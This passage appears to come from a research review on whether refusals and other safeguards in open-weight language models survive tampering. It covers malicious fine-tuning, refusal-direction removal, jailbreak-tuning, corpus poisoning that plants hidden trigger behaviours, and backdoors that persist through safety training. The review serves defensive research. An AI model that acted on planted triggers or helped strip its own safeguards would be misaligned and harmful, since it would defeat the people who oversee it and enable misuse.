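| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.2393 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
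| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

The loss was lower going backwards here and in the 18 comparisons between neighbouring snapshots. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is evidence against the argument that training works equally well in both directions. But the gaps range from 0.0002 to 0.0961, and they are smallest on the safety data, where they matter most. The two Llama 2 models never differed by more than 0.015 on that data.

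A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model moved more easily, because loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, whichever model is learning from it. If the later snapshots wrote more varied answers, the loss going forwards would be higher for that reason alone. Subtracting each snapshot's loss on its own answers would correct for this. The snapshots were also all taken during one short round of fine-tuning, so the experiment never tested returning a fully trained assistant to its base model.

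### Longer pretraining and more fragile weights

Longer pretraining may also make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning, which could work against an attacker. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning on a public set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. OLMo-7B showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens.

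They attribute the drop to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. In controlled experiments, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise worsened predictions of web text more in models that had been pretrained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a similar effect. At first the gains from pretraining outweigh the added sensitivity, but past some point the sensitivity grows faster than the gains.

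A simplified model with two layers and no non-linear steps shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Write σ for the strength of the next feature, d for the width of the network and γ for the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

This is negative for a strong feature, so the noisy network may still improve, but positive for a weak one. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 0.2 raises the noisy network's loss by at least 0.06, even though it improves the network without noise. The noise disrupts each new feature, and the weak features learned late in training help too little to make up for it.

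A lower learning rate can delay the damage, but sometimes the model learns less of the new task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. For four tasks, longer pretraining still eventually left the fine-tuned models worse at predicting web text. For two, it eventually hurt performance on the new task itself.

Springer and colleagues point out that the learning rate confounds the OLMo-1B result. Developers lower the learning rate over the course of pretraining, so checkpoints from a single run differ in their final learning rate as well as in how much text they have seen. The TinyLlama checkpoints that Ji and colleagues used have the same problem. In the small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for every amount of text, and the sensitivity still grew, so the learning rate can't be the whole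 explanation there. However, they also cite a 2024 study of translation by Isik and colleagues in which fine-tuned performance did not decline with longer pretraining.

It is also possible that OLMo-7B was trained on too little text for its size to show a decline. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for OLMo-7B. If we assume that this ratio determines when the decline begins, OLMo-7B would not decline until about 17 trillion tokens.

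These tests all measured lost capability rather than refusals. A model with fragile weights might be harder to misuse, because malicious fine-tuning would damage the abilities an attacker wants. But it might also lose its refusals sooner, so the outcome depends on whether it loses its refusals or those abilities first. Llama 3 8B is only rough evidence, but long pretraining gave it no useful protection. Meta pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and the attacks in TamperBench still removed most of its refusals while reducing its general ability only a little.

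### Planted documents

An attacker who cannot access a model's weights may still be able to put text on the web that ends up in its pretraining data, which is called corpus poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to give each model a hidden response to a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no competing examples of what should follow. The main experiments used a harmless response, a switch to gibberish. More complex behaviour, such as dropping refusals throughout a conversation, could take more documents.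 Ordinary questions about dangerous subjects contain no such rare trigger, so the planted text would have to compete with everything else the corpus contains on the subject.

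## Experiments on the content of pretraining text

Two experiments from 2025 seem to support opposite approaches to choosing pretraining text. Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text made models easier to steer away from toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, which produced models that resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

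### Adding toxic text

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and steering along one of them disturbs others. Li and colleagues suspected that rare concepts suffer most from this. They define the entanglement of a feature i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other features j

where v(i) is the unit vector along the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. An entanglement of 1 means that it coincides with another direction or points exactly the opposite way.

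They first trained a toy model, whose activations have only four dimensions, on sequences from three simple random processes. Each process contributes four features, so the model has to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

which is 0.43 here. In practice the features averaged about 0.8. When one process supplied much less training data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added more of its data, the entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

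They then experimented with real text, using toxicity as the rare concept. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Probes on the attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, were on average only about one percentage point more accurate at recognizing toxic text in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. But more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering acts on the most accurate heads.

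The researchers steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from an automatic rating of the models' continuations of prompts from Toxigen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. The loss is measured per token on ordinary web text and rises as a model becomes less fluent.

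| Steering | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model. With steering it was much less toxic, but strong steering also reduced its fluency more. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which corresponds to going from choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 25. The clean model went only from 13 to 18. Comparing the models at similar losses is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. Under weak steering, the 10% model had lost almost no fluency and was already less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, so reduced fluency doesn't explain its lower toxicity. With more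 than 10% of 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

Preference training gave a similar result. After direct preference optimisation, the clean model scored 38.9 for toxicity, the 10% model 27.5 and the 15% model 26.9, with almost no difference in loss. The score rose to 29.3 at 20%. The preference training result matters more in practice than the steering result, because developers routinely use preference training and it changes the weights themselves. The benefit was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where the clean model scored 39.3 and the 10% model 37.6.

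Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request. It succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the unsteered clean model and on 82% against the unsteered 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be due to chance. The steered 10% model was also the least fluent, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote badly.

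All of these benefits depend on the steering staying in place. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, and the toxicity score is then 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. They could also reverse the steering vector, as West and Aydin suggest. The experiment didn't test this, and it didn't test malicious fine-tuning on any of the models, including those with preference training.

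### Removing text on biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would survive such changes, so they tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. Their filter has two stages. The first takes little compute and flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. It flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The second uses a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to identify the harmless documents among those flagged and put them back.

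In a test that included ordinary web pages, the first stage flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer can discard every flagged document (the researchers call this the strong filter) or use the second-stage classifier to keep more of the ordinary biology. Building both stages and running them over the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

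The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The original questions were flawed, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

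On the repaired multiple-choice questions, the strong filter reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. On the second version, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more text, scores 64.6% and 46.3% on the same two tests, so filtering would have to remove more knowledge from a model like that.

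The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

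Three hundred million tokens is a lot for an attack on safety training, where ten examples can be enough, but it is only about 0.05% of the tokens used to pretrain the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run many more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the benchmark and its accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make. They leave open how much data an attacker would need.

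The filtered models can still use information given in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. The researchers argue that a model adds little if it only repeats what its user could have looked up. That is reasonable for single facts, but less so for a capable model that can combine many sources and correct its user's mistakes. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the weakness by giving trusted customers' models access to the missing documents and withholding them from everyone else.

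Teaching the models falsehoods in place of the missing facts did not help. The researchers added rewritten papers full of errors to the last stage of pretraining, expecting this to make the subject harder to relearn. By one measure the models then learned it slightly more slowly, but their scores before any attack often rose. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

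None of these models had been through safety training, so they had no refusals to lose. The experiment confirms that a model is slow to acquire knowledge it never had. It doesn't test whether filtering makes refusals more durable.

### Disposition and knowledge

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, partly because only the biology experiment includes an attacker who trains the model after the developer has finished. The closest biological counterpart to the steered 4chan model is the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which learned the dangerous material and then had it suppressed. That model did about as well as the filtered ones against ordinary and adversarial prompts, but it lost its protection under fine-tuning, which was never tested on the steered 4chan model.

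O'Brien and colleagues add a second explanation, which is that toxicity is a disposition, while biology is a body of knowledge. A model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a request, and examples of rudeness all teach the same behavior. But learning one laboratory technique teaches a model little about the next, so an attacker has to supply each missing fact. Precise facts also come from a small number of documents that a filter can find, while hostile language is widespread. Even the model trained only on C4, an already cleaned corpus, had a toxicity score of 41.4.

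On this account, filtering should do little to prevent a change of disposition. This was tested with fine-tuning attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants, one of which was pretrained on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant on average than versions of the unfiltered one, and they were considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing a series of harmful questions and answers to imitate. These results support the distinction, but the assistants were much smaller than the biology models and had a different filter, so the subject matter of the removed text may not be the only reason for the contrast.

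*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering pretraining data gives durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple dispositions or niche scientific topics. A likely reason is that a model that knows neighbouring topics needs only a little extra text to learn a narrow one. The paper also cites a filter that proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and notes that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why some succeed and others fail.

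Filtering is harder for computer security than for biology because much of the knowledge needed to attack a system is also needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A developer could remove both, but the model would then be much less useful for ordinary programming.

They also ask whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. The size of the corpus may matter as well. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents lets through about 27 times as many in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens as in one of 550 billion, assuming the subject is equally common in both. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of planted documents needed to teach a model a hidden trigger hardly grew with the amount of clean text in the corpus. If the same is true of ordinary facts, a filter of fixed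 accuracy will protect less as pretraining corpora grow. Nobody has yet tested this on models of very different sizes.

### Building behaviour in from the start

If filtering can't give a model a lasting disposition to refuse, a developer might try to teach one during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web text into safer forms, and O'Brien's group attacked their assistants. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added comments in the voice of a well-behaved assistant. Castillo and colleagues built a separate channel for steering. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, later tested whether the rewritten text protects a model against changes to its activations. The table shows which attacks have been tried on each approach.

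| Approach | Prompts | Changed activations | Benign fine-tuning | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text (Maini and colleagues) | Standard harmful requests | Yes, by Agnihotri and colleagues | Yes | Only a filtered version, by O'Brien and colleagues |
| Assistant's comments (Minder and colleagues) | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steering channel (Castillo and colleagues) | Prompts optimized to cancel steering | Yes | No | No |

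#### Rewritten text

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. They kept the safest text and rewrote the moderately harmful documents as explanations, such as a parent telling a child about the history of lynching. They turned the worst documents into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into essays on why the request was wrong. They also scattered a warning tag through the harmful passages that remained, so that the model would learn to distinguish them from other text.

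After ordinary safety training, all of their 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with almost no harmful requests. The models differed once the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests they complied with after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
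|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest text made matters slightly worse. The researchers' explanation, similar to the one behind the 4chan experiment, is that a model can't learn to handle harmful material it has never seen. But the increase is only five points, and it could be random variation, since Fraser and colleagues found differences of up to nine points between fine-tuning runs that varied only in their random seed. The drop from 38.8% to 8.4% is too large to be explained by such variation.

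It is less clear that the early timing is responsible. When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning tags only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. But including the tags in pretraining also exposes the model to many more of them, so the comparison changes the amount of safety data as well as its timing. The result also matches the elasticity theory's prediction for pretraining text that contains many refusals.

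A search procedure also uses the tags while the model is running. It looks ahead at possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to a tag. Anyone with the weights can switch off this safeguard, as they could a steering vector.

Part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but Minder and colleagues found that the finished model refused 33.2% of them, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, the refusal rate fell to 17.3% and more attacks succeeded.

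Agnihotri and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations of these models and counted refusals of 50 harmful requests. The model with the full recipe refused nearly as often as before. A model with rewritten explanations but no refusals or tags had refused the most requests before the attack, but stopped refusing many of them afterwards. They conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the refusal behaviour more widely through the model. However, the same attack had no effect on Qwen3, although earlier work had found its predecessor Qwen2.5 highly susceptible. The attack may have found the wrong direction in some models, possibly including the one with the full recipe.

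#### An assistant's comments

Minder and colleagues start from the idea that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text and that post-training assembles the assistant from them. To supply a suitable character before post-training, they had a language model with a written constitution of values write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, covering all the harmful ones and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. Each comment followed a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies, which helps connect the assistant with the character.

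The main models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout, some only in the final stage, and some in both. The researchers compared these with a model trained on ordinary text and one trained without the harmful documents, and gave all of them the same post-training.

In moral dilemmas, which the training had not covered, the model that saw comments from the start picked the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Models that saw comments only at the end did not improve. In smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the improvement was only about 2 percentage points. The method may work better with more pretraining, but the two sizes differ in both parameters and amount of text, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

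One experiment also gives direct evidence that some of this behaviour comes from pretraining. It removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested the models on questions to which that article applied. The model that had seen the article in pretraining still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the ordinary model never cited it.

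The results for jailbreaks were different. All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the two trained without them, but adding comments only in the final stage worked at least as well as including them from the start. The tests included an attacker model that revises its prompts after each failure and an automated search for text to add to a request.

The gains in refusal did not last. Removing the refusal direction or changing the conversation format eliminated refusals in every model. Fine-tuning on chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples, the rate stayed at about 2%. This is an easy and useful precaution for a company adapting a model in good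 faith, but an attacker has no reason to take it.

The models with comments lost the most resistance when the researchers removed the refusal direction. Minder and colleagues suggest that the cause may be West and Aydin's paradox, in which a sharper representation of harm gives the attacker a better target. A simpler explanation is that these models refused more at the start and so had more resistance to lose. For the paradox to hold, they would have to end up less safe than the ordinary models.

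The models' moral choices got worse under each of these changes, but less so than their refusals, and the models with early comments still did better than the rest. Minder and colleagues take this to mean that values lie deeper than refusals. However, their tests of values compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a few fixed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model can assign a high probability to the honest option and still write instructions for a crime, so the loss of refusals is the more important result for someone worried about misuse.

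#### A separate steering channel

Castillo and colleagues leave the choice of values open and try to make steering hard to override. They grouped features from a sparse autoencoder into 844 units with plain-language descriptions, then used these to label each segment of the pretraining text. A separate part of the model reads the labels and passes them to the part that predicts the text, which sends nothing back. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the preceding text would be less useful for predicting what comes next, which forces the model to rely on the labels. In normal use the model predicts its own labels for each new segment, and people can steer it by changing them.

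Mancelle-3B responded to this steering about as strongly as two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, responded to instructions in a prompt. Those models had each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, while Mancelle-3B had trained on 500 billion, consisting of 54 billion unique tokens repeated several times. Mancelle-3B is much weaker in other respects, scoring 35% on MMLU compared with 57% for the Qwen model.

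Each attack added something to the user's request to cancel the steering. In the first, a language model proposed additions and kept those that worked. Mancelle-3B retained 92% of its steering score when the researchers derived the labels from example texts and 88% when they derived them from a one-sentence description. The Qwen model and SmolLM3-3B, which were steered by prompts, retained 26% and 19% respectively. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts with labels from example texts and 1 of 33 with labels from descriptions. The third attack optimized numerical inputs that need not correspond to real words, and Mancelle-3B retained 81% of its score.

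Some of this robustness may come from the training examples rather than the channel. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a conventional model of similar size, on the same steered conversations with the target concept written in the prompt. It retained 85% of its steering score under the first attack, nearly as much as Mancelle-3B, but did worse than Mancelle-3B under the harder attacks. The second attacker defeated 21 of its 47 concepts, and it retained at most 42% of its score under the optimized inputs.

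The protection covers what enters through the prompt, but attacks that directly changed Mancelle-3B's activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary methods. The target concepts also came from the AxBench benchmark, so the tests don't show whether the channel could keep a model refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which was not tested, might teach the model to ignore the channel.

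## Comparisons of small and large models

Most of the experiments on pretraining text used models with at most 7 billion parameters, while some open-weight models now have a trillion. A larger model might lose its safeguards more easily, and it might also be more dangerous once they are gone. These two effects are easy to confuse because the StrongREJECT harmfulness score rises both when a model refuses less and when it writes better answers.

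### How easily larger models lose their safeguards

Early evidence on the effect of model size was limited. In 2023, Wan and colleagues compared three sizes of one model. The two larger ones picked up bad behaviour more readily in one experiment, but the largest was the least affected in another. To get a firmer answer, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2.

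Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful, so a model saw no more than 100 harmful answers among thousands of harmless passages from books. The researchers measured each model's StrongREJECT score on 50 harmful requests before and after training, and called the increase the learned score. They then fitted the formula

learned score = a(series) + b(harmful share) + β × log(number of parameters)

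The first two terms account for differences between series and between amounts of harmful data, so β compares large and small models from the same series. After five passes over the data, β was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020 (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters learned about 0.145 more on the 0-to-1 scale. β was already positive after one pass, at 0.037.

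This could mean that safety training is weaker in larger models, or that larger models learn any behaviour from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues mention both explanations and suggest testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. Another of their experiments gives some evidence for the second explanation. They trained the same models on articles hostile to one politician, which has little to do with refusals, and larger models again learned faster (β = 0.040, p = 0.022). The Qwen models that Ji and colleagues trained on film reviews also fit this explanation, since the larger ones changed faster in both directions.

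Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training was less effective at removing a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger from larger models. Faster learning alone doesn't explain this, because it should have made safety training work better on them. Larger models may instead be better at learning that the safety examples apply only when the trigger is absent.

The learned score may also exaggerate the effect of size. Suppose a small and a large model both score 0.7 after the attack, but scored 0.3 and 0.1 before it. The small model's learned score is 0.4 and the large model's is 0.6, although both end up equally harmful. Larger models also tend to write more specific and convincing answers, which raises their scores even if they refuse as often as smaller ones. And the researchers used one training recipe for all sizes, which may have suited some better than others.

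Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. Its estimated slope was −0.063 after five passes, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series because its results looked unusual, so they used an estimate that corrects for picking an extreme case out of eight. They suggest the cause may be distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one. But the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, was also more vulnerable than other models of its size. If that vulnerability explains the trend, the Gemma 2 results don't show how to protect a large model.

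Harmful examples were scarce in these tests. Hossain and colleagues tested models with more plentiful harmful examples, using TamperBench's approach to search for the most damaging settings for each model. Their runs on larger models were preliminary, with 30 trials per attack instead of 40.

| Attack | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 |
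| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | Llama-3-70B | 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Three comparisons can't establish a trend, but they rule out the idea that size protects these models from tampering. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, and because every refusal scores 0, it refused at most 7% of the requests.

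The two studies are compatible. A larger model may need fewer harmful examples, while models of every size become about equally harmful once the attacker has enough of them. The number of examples needed matters most for hosted fine-tuning, where a provider may detect a large number of harmful examples. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use as many as they like, so the TamperBench scores are the better guide for open-weight models.

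*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) removed refusals from 24 open models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. It found that the type of safety training and the architecture predicted how easily refusals could be removed, while size did not.

### What a larger model can do without its refusals

Two models that refuse equally rarely can still differ greatly in what they know. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines knowledge and compliance in one number:

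effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers used a language model to write 1,111 of these requests, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards.

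In this invented example, a small model answers 50% of knowledge questions correctly and a large one answers 80%. Both comply with 10% of dangerous requests as released and with 90% after malicious fine-tuning.

| Invented model | Before | After | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Large | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.64 |

The safeguards are equally fragile in both models, but the large one has a wider gap because it knows more.

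The researchers applied the formula to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The next table gives the biology results for malicious fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. Cells with two numbers show the values before and after the attack. The products are calculated from the rounded accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Safety gap |
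|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
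| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that the gap widens with size. That holds for both families overall, but for different reasons.

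Before tampering, the smallest and largest Llama models both refused almost everything, so nearly all of the widening comes from the tampered versions. Their product of knowledge and compliance rose from 0.33 for the 1B model to 0.68 for the 405B model. With the 1B model's compliance, the 405B model's product would be 0.85 × 0.58, or 0.49. With the 1B model's knowledge, it would be 0.57 × 0.80, or 0.46. Greater knowledge alone therefore adds 0.16, greater compliance alone adds 0.13, and the combination of the two adds the remaining 0.06.

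In Qwen, much of the growth in the gap comes from the original models. Before the attack, the 1.5B model complied with 75% of the dangerous requests and the 72B model with 21%. The gap grew by 0.57 between these two sizes, because the product after the attack rose by 0.24 and the product before it fell by 0.33. More than half of the growth therefore reflects the larger model's better refusals before the attack. Measured from the 0.5B model, the share is about a quarter, because the attack made that model both less accurate and less compliant.

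The size of the safety gap is therefore a poor measure of danger. Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same gap as the 1B model, although its product after the attack is twice as high. Its gap is small only because the model already complied with 39% of the requests before the attack. The researchers left it out of their graphs because they say its results overlap with those of Llama 3.3 70B, but this is roughly true only after the attack. The product after the attack is more relevant to misuse, and it rises with size in Llama and levels off in Qwen above 32 billion parameters.

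Compliance also stops rising at some point. Erasing the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 98% of the biology requests and the 70B models with 99% or 100%. Above 8 billion parameters, any increase in the product therefore has to come from knowledge.

The formula probably understates how much knowledge grows with size. A model that guesses gets 25% of the questions right, so an accuracy of 0.57 overstates what the 1B model knows. The usual correction is

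(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

which gives 0.43 for the 1B model and 0.80 for the 405B model. Knowledge then grows by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.5, compared with 1.4 for compliance. Even this may be generous to the small model, since picking the longest answer beats guessing on these questions.

The formula also leaves out the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's writing. On harmless trivia questions, which need a written answer, the attack lowered the 1B model's quality score from 0.80 to 0.58 and the 405B model's only from 0.97 to 0.92. Multiple-choice accuracy barely reflected this damage. A larger model therefore gives an attacker more knowledge and keeps more of its ability to explain that knowledge.

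Other simplifications could make the result too high or too low. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model complies equally often with requests it can and can't answer. For a hypothetical model that knows half the answers and complies with half the requests, the product is 0.25, but the share of requests it answers correctly could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The knowledge questions are also harmless, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

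Llama 3.1 405B already answers 85% of the biology questions correctly, so the score can hardly rise further for the much more capable models released since. The product after the attack grew faster between 1 and 405 billion parameters on chemistry (from 0.22 to 0.64) and computer security (from 0.21 to 0.54), where accuracy was lower.

Size didn't protect models from losing their refusals by accident either. After fine-tuning on 1,000 safe answers, Llama 3.1 405B complied with 77% of the dangerous biology requests, up from 3%. Compliance here means only that the model didn't refuse, so some of these answers may have been vague or harmless. Still, a company that fine-tunes a very large model in good faith can't assume that the model will keep refusing dangerous requests.

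### Whether newer models hold up better

*Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 study, tested fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models and on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Newer models appeared to be more vulnerable than older ones, even though developers have known about these attacks since 2023. The tampered models gave detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested newer models against tampering that edits a model's weights without fine-tuning. It compared five pairs of older and newer models, including Gemma 2 with Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.8. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. Depending on the pair and the kind of editing method, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 26 percentage points lower to 37 points higher than the older model's.

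The clearest improvement was in OLMo. Before modification, the older and newer models refused about equally often, but after one kind of method, the newer model's refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher. After another kind, the newer model refused slightly less often than the older one. The improvement is also smaller if an attacker can choose the most effective method for each model. In that case, the older model refused about 4% of the requests and the newer one about 11%.

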